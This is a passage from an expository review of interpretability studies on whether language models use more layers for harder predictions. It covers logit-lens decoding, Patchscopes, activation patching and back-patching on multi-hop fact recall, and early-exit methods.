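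Comparing occurrences of the same token also removes the effect of frequency. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, decoded predictions at each layer as recent models wrote out their reasoning, and marked the layer where the prediction for each token came close to the final one. In an answer from GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while symbols after a plus or equals sign settled late. The answer "13" settled late when it first appeared, then at gradually earlier layers as the model repeated it. But this is a single example, and the model can copy a repeated answer instead of working it out again.

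Chen and colleagues also found that responses with a larger share of late-settling tokens were usually more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69 across eight model settings and four sets of problems. This compares more and less successful responses, so it doesn't establish that hard problems take more layers. A response with more formulas and fewer connecting words would have a larger share of late-settling tokens even if every operation stayed at the same layer.

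The simple form of the objection doesn't apply to Gupta and colleagues' result for multi-token facts, since a lens would not guess "City" by default. But the preceding words "New York" are enough to suggest it. The model has to look up a fact to produce the first token, but only has to complete a familiar name to produce the third, so the gap between them may reflect two different operations that each happen at fixed layers. The objection doesn't apply at all to the patching experiment, which doesn't decode anything. But that experiment shows the order of two stages within a task and doesn't compare easy questions with hard ones.

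### Family stories of two to ten steps

Curth and colleagues varied the difficulty of the task while keeping the form of the answer the same. They used a generator called CLUTRR to write short stories about family relations, with no distracting details. In one two-step story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The text stops just before stating how Elizabeth is related to Michael, and the model has to continue with "daughter". Longer stories contain more links, up to ten. The answer is always one of 14 relation words, each a single token, so the model has to find it in one pass through its layers.

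They generated 100 stories for each number of steps and tested pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with about 120 million to 14 billion parameters. They chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because they wanted to know how close each state was to being directly readable, without correcting for what later layers would do. In every model, relation words became readable around two thirds of the way through the layers.

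In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length, and it stayed poor throughout. In several larger models (Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. The results from the smaller models are weak evidence against the view, because a model that can't solve the long stories wouldn't be expected to use more layers on them.

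Default guesses could still explain part of the difference. In the larger models, the total probability of the 14 relation words also rose sooner for short stories. Once relation words are readable, a model that always favoured "brother" would get some stories right without following the chain. Fixed guessing can't explain accuracy above that of the best fixed guess, but Curth and colleagues don't separate accuracy above that level from accuracy that guessing could produce. The accuracy curves also describe groups of 100 stories, so they don't give a layer for each story.

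Activation patching provides a test that doesn't depend on decoding. Curth and colleagues took stories with only brothers and sisters and changed one relation, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the correct answer changed too. They then ran the changed story, restored the original state at one token and one layer, and measured how far the original answer came back. Let d be the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one:

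recovery = max(0, (d_patched − d_changed) / (d_original − d_changed))

A score of 1 means that the patch fully restores the original preference. As in the Colosseum example, a patch at the changed word works only until later tokens have picked up the relation, and a patch at the last token works only once the relation has reached that token. In the layers between, where neither patch works well, the information is still moving to the last token.

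In longer stories, recovery at the changed word generally dropped at earlier layers, so the relation began to spread sooner. Recovery at the last token also tended to rise at earlier layers, but not in stories with a wider range of relations. If pretrained models use more layers for longer stories, they seem to do so by starting earlier rather than finishing later.

The default-guess objection does not apply to these results, because a default answer would not change in response to a single changed relation. But a longer story has more tokens after the changed word, and each can carry some of the changed information, so restoring one position may have less effect even if the model does the same computation at the same layers. The samples were also small, with at most 30 stories per setting, and included only stories in which the change altered the model's answer, whether or not either answer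 was right.

Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues (2025) saw no effect of difficulty partly because they averaged over whole answers. They add that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty loosely, since word problems and contest problems differ in much more than the number of reasoning steps, and that the size and direction of layer outputs are hard to interpret. To check the last point, Curth and colleagues applied those measures of layer outputs to the family stories and found only small, inconsistent differences between short and long stories in pretrained models. The measures seem less sensitive than decoding or patching, though a weak effect in pretrained models would produce similar results.

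### What fine-tuning changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of the stories, rewarding only the correct answer token. In one version they updated all the weights. In the other they applied LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to existing weights, only to the attention parts. Both versions learned to solve new stories of up to ten steps.

In the fully fine-tuned models, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories, most clearly in the larger models. Of the logit lens results, this one best withstands the objection, because the models ended up solving short and long stories alike, so better guessing on the short ones can't explain the gap. But this training also destroyed the models' general ability. On ordinary text, GPT-2 Large's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, rose from 15.6 to more than 1,000.

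With LoRA, the perplexity of GPT-2 Large rose only to 15.7, although it rose much more in the smaller Pythia models. According to the logit lens, LoRA models solved stories of every length at about the same depth. Patching, however, showed that in both versions, information about the relations started to spread earlier in longer stories and finished arriving at the last token later. So in LoRA models, difficulty changed which layers were causal but had little effect on the readout layer.

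Curth and colleagues think that a model which still has to predict ordinary text can't freely reassign its layers, since it uses the early ones to join word pieces. LoRA models also handled stories of 11 to 15 steps, which were not in their training data. Fully fine-tuned models did worse on these stories, possibly because full fine-tuning had already spread the work for ten steps over all the available layers, leaving none for further steps.

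### Where difficulty makes little difference

The clearest evidence on the other side comes from tests on multiple-choice questions. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets, which range from common sense to graduate-level science. They used the logit lens to rank the four option letters after each layer and looked for the layer at which the average rank of the model's final choice improved most.

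| Dataset | Qwen3-4B: layer | Qwen3-4B: final accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: layer | Llama-3.1-8B: final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 25 | 86% | 18 | 80% |
| QASC | 25 | 72% | 18 | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 61% | 18 | 59% |
| SuperGPQA | 25 | 41% | 23 | 32% |

In Qwen3-4B, the choice must have settled around layer 25 for nearly every question. Just before that layer, the average rank of the eventual choice was between 2.2 and 2.5, close to the 2.5 expected from a random order. Just after it, the average was between 1.01 and 1.09, which leaves little room for differences between questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average after the jump was still between 1.4 and 2.0, so many choices settled later. Llama's one exception, SuperGPQA, is also the dataset on which its final accuracy was closest to guessing.

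The answer letter can appear at a fixed layer even if the reasoning behind it finishes at different layers. The model might identify the right option at layer 12 for an easy question and at layer 22 for a hard one, but convert it to a letter such as "B" only at layer 25 in both cases. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal themselves suggest that the layer has a role specific to multiple-choice questions. In the family stories, the relation word is itself the answer, so a result the model reaches earlier can also become readable earlier.

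The best evidence that one operation can take more layers on some inputs comes from a much simpler task. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) took words that normally form a single token and split them into several, such as "ant", "ic", "ipa" and "tion". It then patched the state at the last piece, one layer at a time, to find when that state was enough to recover the word's usual representation. Recovering 80 per cent of words took until layer 2 for words in two pieces and until layer 6, 19 per cent of the way through the model, for words in six.

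This result doesn't depend on a decoded guess, and the operation is the same in every case. But the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. The number of layers also differed between words with the same number of pieces. Among three-piece words, the state was sufficient by layer 3 if only the middle piece distinguished the two words in a pair, and by layer 5 if the first piece did.

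## The view that a lookup can happen at several depths and in no fixed order

Some questions involve recalling two facts in sequence. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon, who links the two facts, is called the bridge entity. Each layer runs only once, so a model that answers correctly in one pass must either recall facts at more than one depth or reach the answer without going through Lennon.

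*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that, in the models it tested, the bridge entity tends to appear in early layers and the answer in later ones. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied longer questions and often found the final answer in earlier layers than the bridge entity. It concludes that models don't work through the steps in a fixed order of layers.

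### Turning a state into text

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced the decoding method that both studies use. Where the logit lens reveals little in early layers, Patchscopes makes the model write a description of the state:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as the query about "Imagine", and save the state of one token after layer l.
2. Take a second prompt that calls for a description. It contains a few examples, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, "x".
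3. Run the model on the second prompt and overwrite the state of "x" at some layer m with the saved state: h_m(x) ← h_l(source token).
4. Let the run continue, and check whether the resulting text names the entity.

The method produces "Country in the United Kingdom" when applied to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at layers 1 and 2 of the model Vicuna 13B. It produces a description of a royal title at layer 4, and a description of Diana herself only at layer 6.

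The second run can't take anything more from the source prompt, but its remaining layers can add information, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. If the saved state represented only the song, the model might still write that "Imagine" is a song by John Lennon, but it would have looked up Lennon during the decoding.

### The bridge entity before the answer

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-step queries from Wikidata, an open database of facts. For each model, they removed the queries it could answer with a part missing, which left between 70,000 and 74,000. A model that completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono", for example, may just be naming a famous person. If it gives the same answer to "The spouse of Imagine is", it may be relying on how often the song and Ono occur together.

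From these they drew one group of queries where the model answered both the full query and its first step correctly, and another where it answered each step correctly on its own but got the full query wrong. For LLaMA 3 8B, the groups contained 379 and 371 queries. The researchers used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the last token of the subject ("Imagine") and for the answer at the last token of the query ("is"). They patched each saved state into every layer of the second prompt and sampled three texts each time, so a state from a 32-layer model had about 96 chances to produce the right name. The table gives the average layer at which the name first appeared.

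| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, query answered correctly | Bridge entity, query answered wrongly | Answer, query answered correctly | Answer, query answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
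| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

On average, the bridge entity appears before the answer in every model. Biran and colleagues infer that the early layers carry out the first lookup, and the middle and upper layers the second. They suggest that the second lookup fails when it starts so late that the remaining layers don't hold the fact it needs. Layer-specific weights cause the same problem in small transformers trained on invented facts.

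If they are right, the bridge entity should appear at a later layer in the queries that a model gets wrong than in those it gets right. In LLaMA 3 8B it appears three layers later. The delay is smaller in three other models, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appears slightly earlier in the queries answered wrongly. The averages also leave out every query in which Patchscopes never found the entity. For the bridge entity in LLaMA 3 8B, that was 54 per cent of each group. The two groups also contain different questions, so a late bridge entity could accompany a failure without causing it. For example, an obscure song might take more layers to identify and also have a performer whose spouse is harder to recall.

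The order also depends on the token position. The bridge entity often appears at the last token of the query too, but not reliably before the answer. Among correctly answered queries, it appears later than the answer on average in LLaMA 2 13B and both LLaMA 3 models (layer 14.3 versus 13.5 in LLaMA 3 8B). The two lookups could still happen in sequence, because the last token could use the representation of Lennon at "Imagine" without first building its own.

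### Back-patching

To test whether failed queries run out of suitable layers, Biran and colleagues fed late states back into early ones. Suppose that a model has combined "John Lennon" and "spouse" at the last token by layer 18, but that only layer 10 has weights for the fact about Yoko Ono. Back-patching would then work as follows:

1. Run the query and save the state of the last token after layer 18, the source layer.
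2. Run the same query again from the start.
3. After layer 8, the target layer, overwrite the state of the last token with the saved one: h_8 ← h_18.
4. Let the run continue. Layer 10 now receives Lennon and the relation together and can add Yoko Ono to the stream.

The patch only sends the state through layers 9 to 18 a second time. It adds no weights and no information from outside the query.

For each query that a model had answered wrongly, the researchers tried patching between pairs of source and target layers, at either the subject token or the last token. They counted the query as repaired if any pair produced the right answer. Patching repaired between 32 and 66 per cent of the queries, depending on the model and the token. The highest rate came from patching the subject token in Pythia 6.9B, which repaired 134 of 202 queries. In LLaMA 3 8B, the rate was 39 per cent at the subject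 token and 47 per cent at the last token.

The successful pairs at the last token of LLaMA 2 13B mostly led from upper layers to lower ones, as the explanation predicts. Other studies also suggest that early layers can recall facts that later ones can't. In the small transformer of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer reproduced the final state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-step questions. For single facts, the upper layers had only learned to pass on an answer that was already there. Training those layers further on single facts, presented as internal states instead of words, made the model much better at the two-step questions it had failed. In models that add image input to an existing language model, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) restored factual recall by copying in MLP outputs from the original language model,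 most effectively in the early layers.

### What a repair shows

The figure of 66 per cent depends on a best-layer-in-hindsight choice, which means picking the best pair of layers for each query after seeing the results for all of them. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the source comes after the target. If each pair had a chance p of producing the right answer by accident, and the pairs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

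1 − (1 − p)^496

With p at only 0.2 per cent, this comes to 63 per cent. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so the real pairs are far from independent, and accidents probably explain much less than this. But the calculation shows why a success rate over all pairs needs to be compared with that of another patch with the same number of attempts. The same criterion makes it uninformative that back-patching kept 100 per cent of the correctly answered queries correct, because a query counted as correct if just one pair left its answer unchanged.

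Biran and colleagues say the figures measure potential and that back-patching isn't a practical method, because nobody can choose the pair in advance. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the same kind of criterion in an earlier repair. For example, they copied the state for "the company that created Visual Basic Script" to the place where "The current CEO of" needed its subject. Vicuna 13B answered correctly in 50 per cent of 46 cases with the patch, against about 20 per cent without it.

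Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, added a control that patched in a state from another prompt with a different answer. The model, SmolLM3-3B, solves 96 per cent of one-step sums about weekdays but only 36 per cent of two-step ones. Serval tried 78 pairs of layers and retested the best two. Patching from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control by 3 to 9 percentage points in different runs. Patching from layer 19 to layer 10 beat it by 9 points in one run but made almost no difference in the others. Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where the second step happens. Sums about weekdays may not behave like recalled facts, but the gains were far smaller than 66 per cent when every question used the same pair of layers.

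A patch can also help without supplying the missing fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes a version of Pythia-410M that could complete statements of certain facts but produced none of them when the prompt was a list. Copying in the state from the matching statement at layer 4 restored 96 per cent of the answers, and using a statement of a different fact restored 95 per cent. Since a state from the wrong fact worked almost as well, the patch must have supplied something about the form of the prompt. In models that process images, *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared back-patching on image tokens with back-patching on equivalent text, to separate its effect from that of extra computation. Back-patching on images usually helped more, but for factual recall in two of the models, back-patching on text did better in over half of the settings.

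The repaired queries therefore show that many models have the facts they need and that some route through their existing layers leads to the answer, but they don't show that each failure happened because the later layers lacked a fact.

### Final answers before bridge entities

Liu and colleagues used MQuAKE, the question set on which the depth score stayed flat, because it includes questions of up to four steps. A four-step question might be "The capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of Imagine was born is", whose steps give Lennon, Ono, Japan and Tokyo. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions where the model answered both the full question and each step correctly.

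If the model carried out the steps in layer order, Lennon should be decodable at "Imagine" at an earlier layer than Tokyo is at the last token. The table compares the average earliest layers at which such answers can be decoded, first for all the Patchscopes texts and then for only the 10% of each question's texts that are most similar to the question.

| Model | Steps | First bridge entity, all texts | Final answer, all texts | First bridge entity, filtered | Final answer, filtered |
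|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 |
| | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 |

For four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer appears, on average, at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. This is the only case in the comparison where the final answer comes before the first bridge entity. In three-step questions, the final answer also appears before some of the later bridge entities, but in GPT-J that reversal disappears after filtering.

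Counts for single questions vary more than the averages do. For each question where the researchers could decode both the first bridge entity and the final answer in Llama 3 8B, they recorded which came first.

| Steps | Questions | Final answer strictly earlier | Final answer earlier or at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37.2% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 185 | 46.0% | 58.9% |
| 4 | 116 | 69.8% | 80.2% |

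The final answer came before the bridge entity in about 96 of 258 two-step questions, so more than a third didn't follow the order suggested by the averages (4.6 for the bridge entity and 10.1 for the answer). Liu and colleagues write that they see no inversion in two-step questions, which is true only of those averages. The counts cover fewer than half of the correctly answered two-step questions, because Patchscopes missed at least one of the two entities in the rest.

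### Early recall and later extraction

Liu and colleagues propose that the inversions occur because early MLP layers recall many related facts at once, with different strengths, and attention in later layers picks out what fits the question. Their proposal extends an earlier account of single-fact recall and includes two kinds of recall, vertical and horizontal. Vertical recall builds up over the layers at one token, so that "Imagine" brings up Lennon and Lennon makes Ono more likely. Horizontal recall happens at later tokens, where more of the question is available. By the last token, the words "capital", "country" and "Imagine" might together bring up Tokyo, even if no earlier position has settled on Ono or Japan.

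Liu and colleagues write the probability of the final answer as a sum over routes. For a question x with subject e_0, bridge entities e_1 to e_(k−1) and answer e_k, it is roughly

P(e_k | x) ≈ P(step by step | x) · P(e_1 | e_0) · ... · P(e_k | e_(k−1)) + P(direct | x) · P(e_k | direct, x) + other routes

The chance that every lookup succeeds falls as the question gets longer. If each lookup independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time, two will both succeed 81 per cent of the time, and four will all succeed 66 per cent. Direct recall would then account for a larger share of the correct answers to long questions, provided its reliability doesn't fall as fast. This would explain why inversions become more common with more steps.

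On this account, the sequence that Biran and colleagues found is the most likely route for short questions, and other routes operate alongside it. Back-patching would then help because copying a late state into an early layer strengthens the early recall of the answer. Both explanations assume that early layers are good at recalling facts, so the answers that back-patching corrects aren't evidence for one over the other.

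The accounts differ more on where a lookup happens. If two lookups run in sequence, each happens at a particular layer. If recall is broad and parallel, a fact may become partly available at several tokens and layers, and no single layer carries out the lookup.

### A lookup, a shortcut or noise

The four-step result in Llama 3 8B is hard to explain as a series of lookups. The final answer first appears at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the subject of the question first becomes decodable at its own token at layer 4.4. A model can't look up the performer, spouse, birthplace and capital before it has identified the song. An answer that appears this early has to come from a more direct association or from chance.

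Both studies record the earliest success, so chance is a serious possible explanation. Suppose the text decoded from any early layer mentions a common answer such as "Japan" by accident one time in five. The first success would then come at about layer 5 on average, without any lookup. If longer questions have common answers more often, these accidental matches would also make inversions more common as the number of steps increases.

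Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found accidental successes of this kind. They trained a model on invented people with randomly assigned preferences, then used Patchscopes to decode its states with a copy without this training. The copy named the right favourite sport 24 per cent of the time and the right board game 27 per cent of the time, but almost never the right food or drink. The researchers attribute this to the small number of possible sports and games, combined with a method that counts a success at any target layer. Biran and colleagues decoded the correct answer for 40 per cent of the queries that LLaMA 3 8B got wrong. The model may have had the answer and failed to use it, or the decoding may have supplied it.

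Liu and colleagues warn that early layers can yield random text with common names in it, a problem that filtering reduces. A second filter, which removes the least similar 90 per cent of texts across the whole dataset, moves the final answer to four-step questions from layer 4.6 to layer 10.3 at the subject token, so much of the early decoding there was probably noise. At the last token, it moves the answer only from 4.2 to 5.8, which is still before the first bridge entity at 5.9, but by only 0.1 of a layer. The filters also can't remove text that names the right answer by chance, because a text about Tokyo will resemble a question about a capital whether or not the model has retrieved Tokyo as the answer.

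Memorised shortcuts are another explanation. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could name the United States because her name often appears near it in text, without recalling the year. Biran and colleagues' filters exclude some of these cases. Liu and colleagues require the model to answer each step correctly, but this doesn't exclude shortcuts, since a model can know each step and still take one. Models do much worse when ordinary text can't provide a shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that four models, including GPT-4o, learned separate invented facts perfectly but combined them no better than chance unless they wrote out the intermediate step.

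In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) give the best evidence that one model uses both routes. They gave Llama 3 3B two-step tasks and used the logit lens to measure how highly the intermediate answer ranked at any layer. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite nearly always appeared first, but when it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. Across all the tasks, 82 per cent of examples showed either a strong sign of the intermediate answer or hardly any. Patchscopes and interventions on the model's states supported this division. The model tended to answer directly on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result close to the answer's vector. The early answers in Liu and colleagues' data could therefore be genuine outputs of the model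 even if they did not result from several lookups.

Causal tests could show whether the early answers matter. Liu and colleagues ran each question with noise added to the subject, then copied single states from that run into the normal one. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few tokens in early layers lowered the probability of the right answer more than disturbing the subject token did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last tokens than at the subject. But the inversion is clear in Llama 3 8B, while GPT-J shows none on average against the first bridge entity. So the early answers are easiest to decode in the model where the early states at those tokens matter less. The effect in GPT-J also shows only that information from the subject has reached the last tokens and influences the output. That information could be the song or its performer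 rather than the final answer.

The causal evidence for lookups in sequence also leaves open the possibility of a single, direct lookup. Biran and colleagues blocked attention from the subject to the last token over seven layers at a time. Using this and two decoding methods, they found important information passing between the two tokens in 78 to 97 per cent of correctly answered queries. But a model that went straight from "Imagine" to "Yoko Ono" would also need to pass information between those tokens.

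*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether a description such as "the singer of 'Superstition'" increased a model's internal recall of the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, and whether increasing that recall made the model use its stored information about him more. For some types of relation, both held in more than 80 per cent of prompts. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Whether a model goes through the bridge entity therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of fact, and when it answers a question directly, there is no first lookup to find at any layer.

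## Whether an answer that can be read early is finished early

With early exit, a model outputs the word it can decode at an intermediate layer and skips the remaining layers. Engineers use it to make models faster, but it also tests whether an answer that can be read at a layer is finished there. If the text is as good as the full model's, the states at the exit layers were enough to produce it. If the text gets worse, the skipped layers were doing something that the decoded words did not show.

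### When to stop

Much of the later work builds on a method that Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, applied to T5, an older model from Google. T5's encoder reads the whole input first, and then its decoder, here with eight layers, writes the output one token at a time. Only the decoder exits early. After each decoder layer l, the method computes a distribution over the vocabulary and a confidence score c_l between 0 and 1:

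p_l = softmax(W · h_l)

The decoder stops after the first layer where c_l reaches a threshold λ, and outputs the most likely word under p_l. If no layer reaches the threshold, it outputs the most likely word at the last layer.

The best of three confidence scores was the gap between the two highest probabilities in p_l. The second was the cosine similarity between the states after layers l − 1 and l, since a state that has stopped changing might be finished. The third came from a small classifier that predicted whether the current top word matches the final one.

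Suppose that a model is completing "The Colosseum is in the city of", with a threshold of 0.6.

| After layer | Likeliest word | Second word | Confidence (gap) | Exit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the" (0.30) | "Rome" (0.22) | 0.08 | No |
| 2 | "Rome" (0.50) | "Milan" (0.20) | 0.30 | No |
| 3 | "Rome" (0.80) | "Milan" (0.08) | 0.72 | Yes |

The readout layer is 2, but the model exits after layer 3. With a threshold of 0.25, it would exit after layer 2 with the same answer, and with a threshold of 0.05, it would exit after layer 1 and output "the". So the exit layer depends on the threshold as well as the model.

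A wrong word near the start of a text can affect everything after it, so Schuster and colleagues used a threshold that begins slightly higher and falls:

λ_t = 0.9 · λ + 0.1 · e^(−τ·t/N)

Here t is the token's position in the output, N is the maximum length, and τ sets how fast the threshold falls. With λ = 0.6 and τ = 4, the threshold drops from 0.64 to about 0.54.

To choose λ, they required the early-exit text to differ from the full model's text by at most a tolerance δ on average, with 95 per cent confidence. They started with a strict threshold, lowered it in steps and tested each value on n calibration prompts. If D is the average difference they measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, then a threshold that really breaks the tolerance would produce a difference this small with a probability of at most

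p = e^(−2n · max(0, δ − D)²)

They stopped at the first threshold with p above 0.05 and used the one before it. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, a measured difference of 0.05 gives p = 0.007 and passes, while a difference of 0.08 gives p = 0.45 and fails. In practice they used a somewhat tighter bound. The guarantee covers the average difference between whole texts, so it doesn't ensure any particular word is right.

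At this tolerance, the probability gap let the model use an average of 5.7 of its 8 decoder layers per token for news summaries, 3.4 for translations and 1.7 for short answers to questions. The similarity between successive states saved no layers on summaries and almost none on translations. Kaplan (2026), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, found the same weakness in a current model, where this similarity barely correlated with whether the early word was acceptable, so a state can evidently change very little while its top word is still wrong.

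### States that later tokens need

Suppose the model exits after layer 3 at the position where it predicts "Rome". At the next position, layer 5 needs to read the earlier position's state after layer 4, which was never computed. Schuster and colleagues therefore copy the state after layer 3 to all the skipped layers. Each of these layers then applies its own key and value matrices to the copy to prepare it for attention.

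Researchers tested whether copying a token's exit-layer state into the layers it skipped does any harm. They chose each exit in hindsight, at the earliest layer whose top word matched the final layer's, so only the copied states could change the text. The decoder used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and its summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with the reference summaries, against 38.32 for the full model. When the researchers instead copied the keys and values that the exit layer had already computed, the score fell to 23.02.

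The upper decoder layers at earlier positions therefore supplied almost nothing needed to predict later words. But unlike an ordinary language model, this one had an encoder that had already processed the whole article, and the researchers had trained every decoder layer to predict the next word. Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, found that copying in Llama 2 worked for short outputs but caused errors to build up in long ones. One translation ended with the stray word "inoculation". In a version they had trained for early exit, the same method produced one fragment repeated endlessly.

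### After the top word settles

A token's prediction saturates at the layer after which the top-ranked word no longer changes. This is a stricter criterion than the readout layer, because a word can rank first at one layer, drop, and rank first again later. The saturation layer is essentially the prediction depth that Belrose and colleagues measured with the tuned lens.

Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, studied what the model computes after its top prediction stops changing. They applied the logit lens to GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, on 60,000 tokens of news text, and analysed the tokens for which the top prediction was fixed within the first 85 per cent of the layers. The lower-ranked predictions tended to settle in order of rank. In one example, the top word, "toy", was fixed at layer 44, the second, "ball", at layer 45 and the third, "ribbon",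 at layer 46. The researchers propose that the model performs a series of tasks, choosing the top word, then the second, and so on. A simple classifier could identify which of five such tasks the model was on from a single hidden state with 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

They also tested the idea by patching. GPT2-XL predicted "artist" at two places in the same text, but the prediction saturated at layer 25 in the first and layer 40 in the second. Copying the output of layer 25 from the first place into the second made the prediction there saturate immediately. Across 200 such pairs, states from the saturation layer or later usually had this effect, while states from earlier layers almost never did. The researchers interpret this as a switch that makes later layers move on to the next task. But a state from after saturation already has "artist" as its top prediction,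 and the later layers didn't change that in the original run. They may also leave it unchanged in the new run, without any switch.

The order of settling may also have a simpler explanation. The top few words settled in order even in a GPT2-XL with random weights, which can't have learned to choose a second-best word. In a long list of scores, the gap between the first and second is usually larger than the gaps just below it. If the top four scores are 10, 7, 6.5 and 6.4, a change of 0.2 can swap the third and fourth words but can't change which word is first. Small updates in late layers would then keep reordering the lower ranks after the top word had settled, whatever those layers were computing.

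The later layers still matter to the output because chatbots often choose at random among several likely words, in proportion to their probabilities. A change in the second- or third-ranked word can therefore change the text. Runners-up that settle early also seem to be better guesses. When GPT2-XL's top-ranked word was wrong, the second-ranked word was right 32 per cent of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17 per cent of the time if it was still changing at the last layer. Some of this gap may arise because words settle sooner in easier contexts.

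In the "artist" example, the layer at which the same word can be read out also differs by 15 between two places in one text. The model may have had to do different computations in those places, so the example doesn't establish that one operation ran at two depths.

### Which tokens can exit early

Shan and colleagues ran every token through all the layers of chat versions of Llama 2 and measured the earliest layer whose top word matched the last layer's. In the 32-layer version, the average was between about layer 20 and layer 25, depending on the task and language. They write that at most 11 per cent of tokens needed the last layer, but in their own results for the 40-layer version, the share was 36 per cent for summaries.

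When a word was split into several tokens, the first token needed more layers than the rest, as did the first token of "New York City" in Gupta and colleagues' results. Nouns and adjectives had the lowest average exit layers among common words, between 19 and 20, while determiners averaged 25.7 and punctuation 26.8. This reverses the order that Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens. Shan and colleagues decoded with the model's own output matrix, which doesn't favor common words in early layers. Their figures also come from translations, where the source sentence largely determines the nouns but leaves more freedom in punctuation and articles. The average exit layer for a type of word therefore depends on both the decoder and the task.

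The spread of exit layers also depends on the exit rule. *ADEPT* (Yoo, Malla and colleagues, 2026) let each token in GPT2-XL exit once its state pointed in nearly the same direction as the sum of its earlier states. With a strict similarity threshold, the exits clustered in a narrow range of layers, and as the threshold was lowered, they spread over more layers. Two older methods, which used one token to decide for the whole prompt, exited mostly in the last quarter of the model.

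After an exit in this system, a trained network still has to predict the final state from the intermediate ones, and with 184 million parameters it is about as large as six of GPT2-XL's layers. Training also explains much of the apparent saving. On a collection of news text, the system cut computation by 20 per cent and still predicted words slightly better than the unmodified model, but only the added network had been trained on this kind of text. Once Yoo and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on the same text, they could save only 3 per cent without making its predictions worse.

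### Whether difficulty is predictable

If each token had a stable difficulty that determined how many layers it needed, a good classifier should be able to predict that difficulty. In *A Simple Hash-Based Early Exiting Approach For Language Understanding and Generation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this with BERT, an early transformer that classifies text. They attached a classifier to each of its 12 layers and recorded which layers judged the relation between two sentences correctly. They then trained other networks on 8,000 of these records to predict which layers would judge new sentence pairs correctly.

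Most of the networks were no more accurate than always giving the most common answer for each layer. The best, another BERT, was only slightly more accurate. It found about half of the cases in which a layer was wrong, and 39 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. Predictions for single tokens in a name-labelling task were similarly poor.

The researchers then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed exit layer, for example by sorting words by frequency, and trained the model with these exits in place. The result was as good as or better than earlier methods that estimated difficulty. Training can thus adapt a model to exits that take no account of context, which means that a good result with a trained exit rule doesn't show that the rule found the layer where the original model finished. These are older classifiers with a few possible answers, however, and difficulty may be easier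 to predict in current language models. (The next section covers models that learn when to stop as part of their design.)

### Savings in current models

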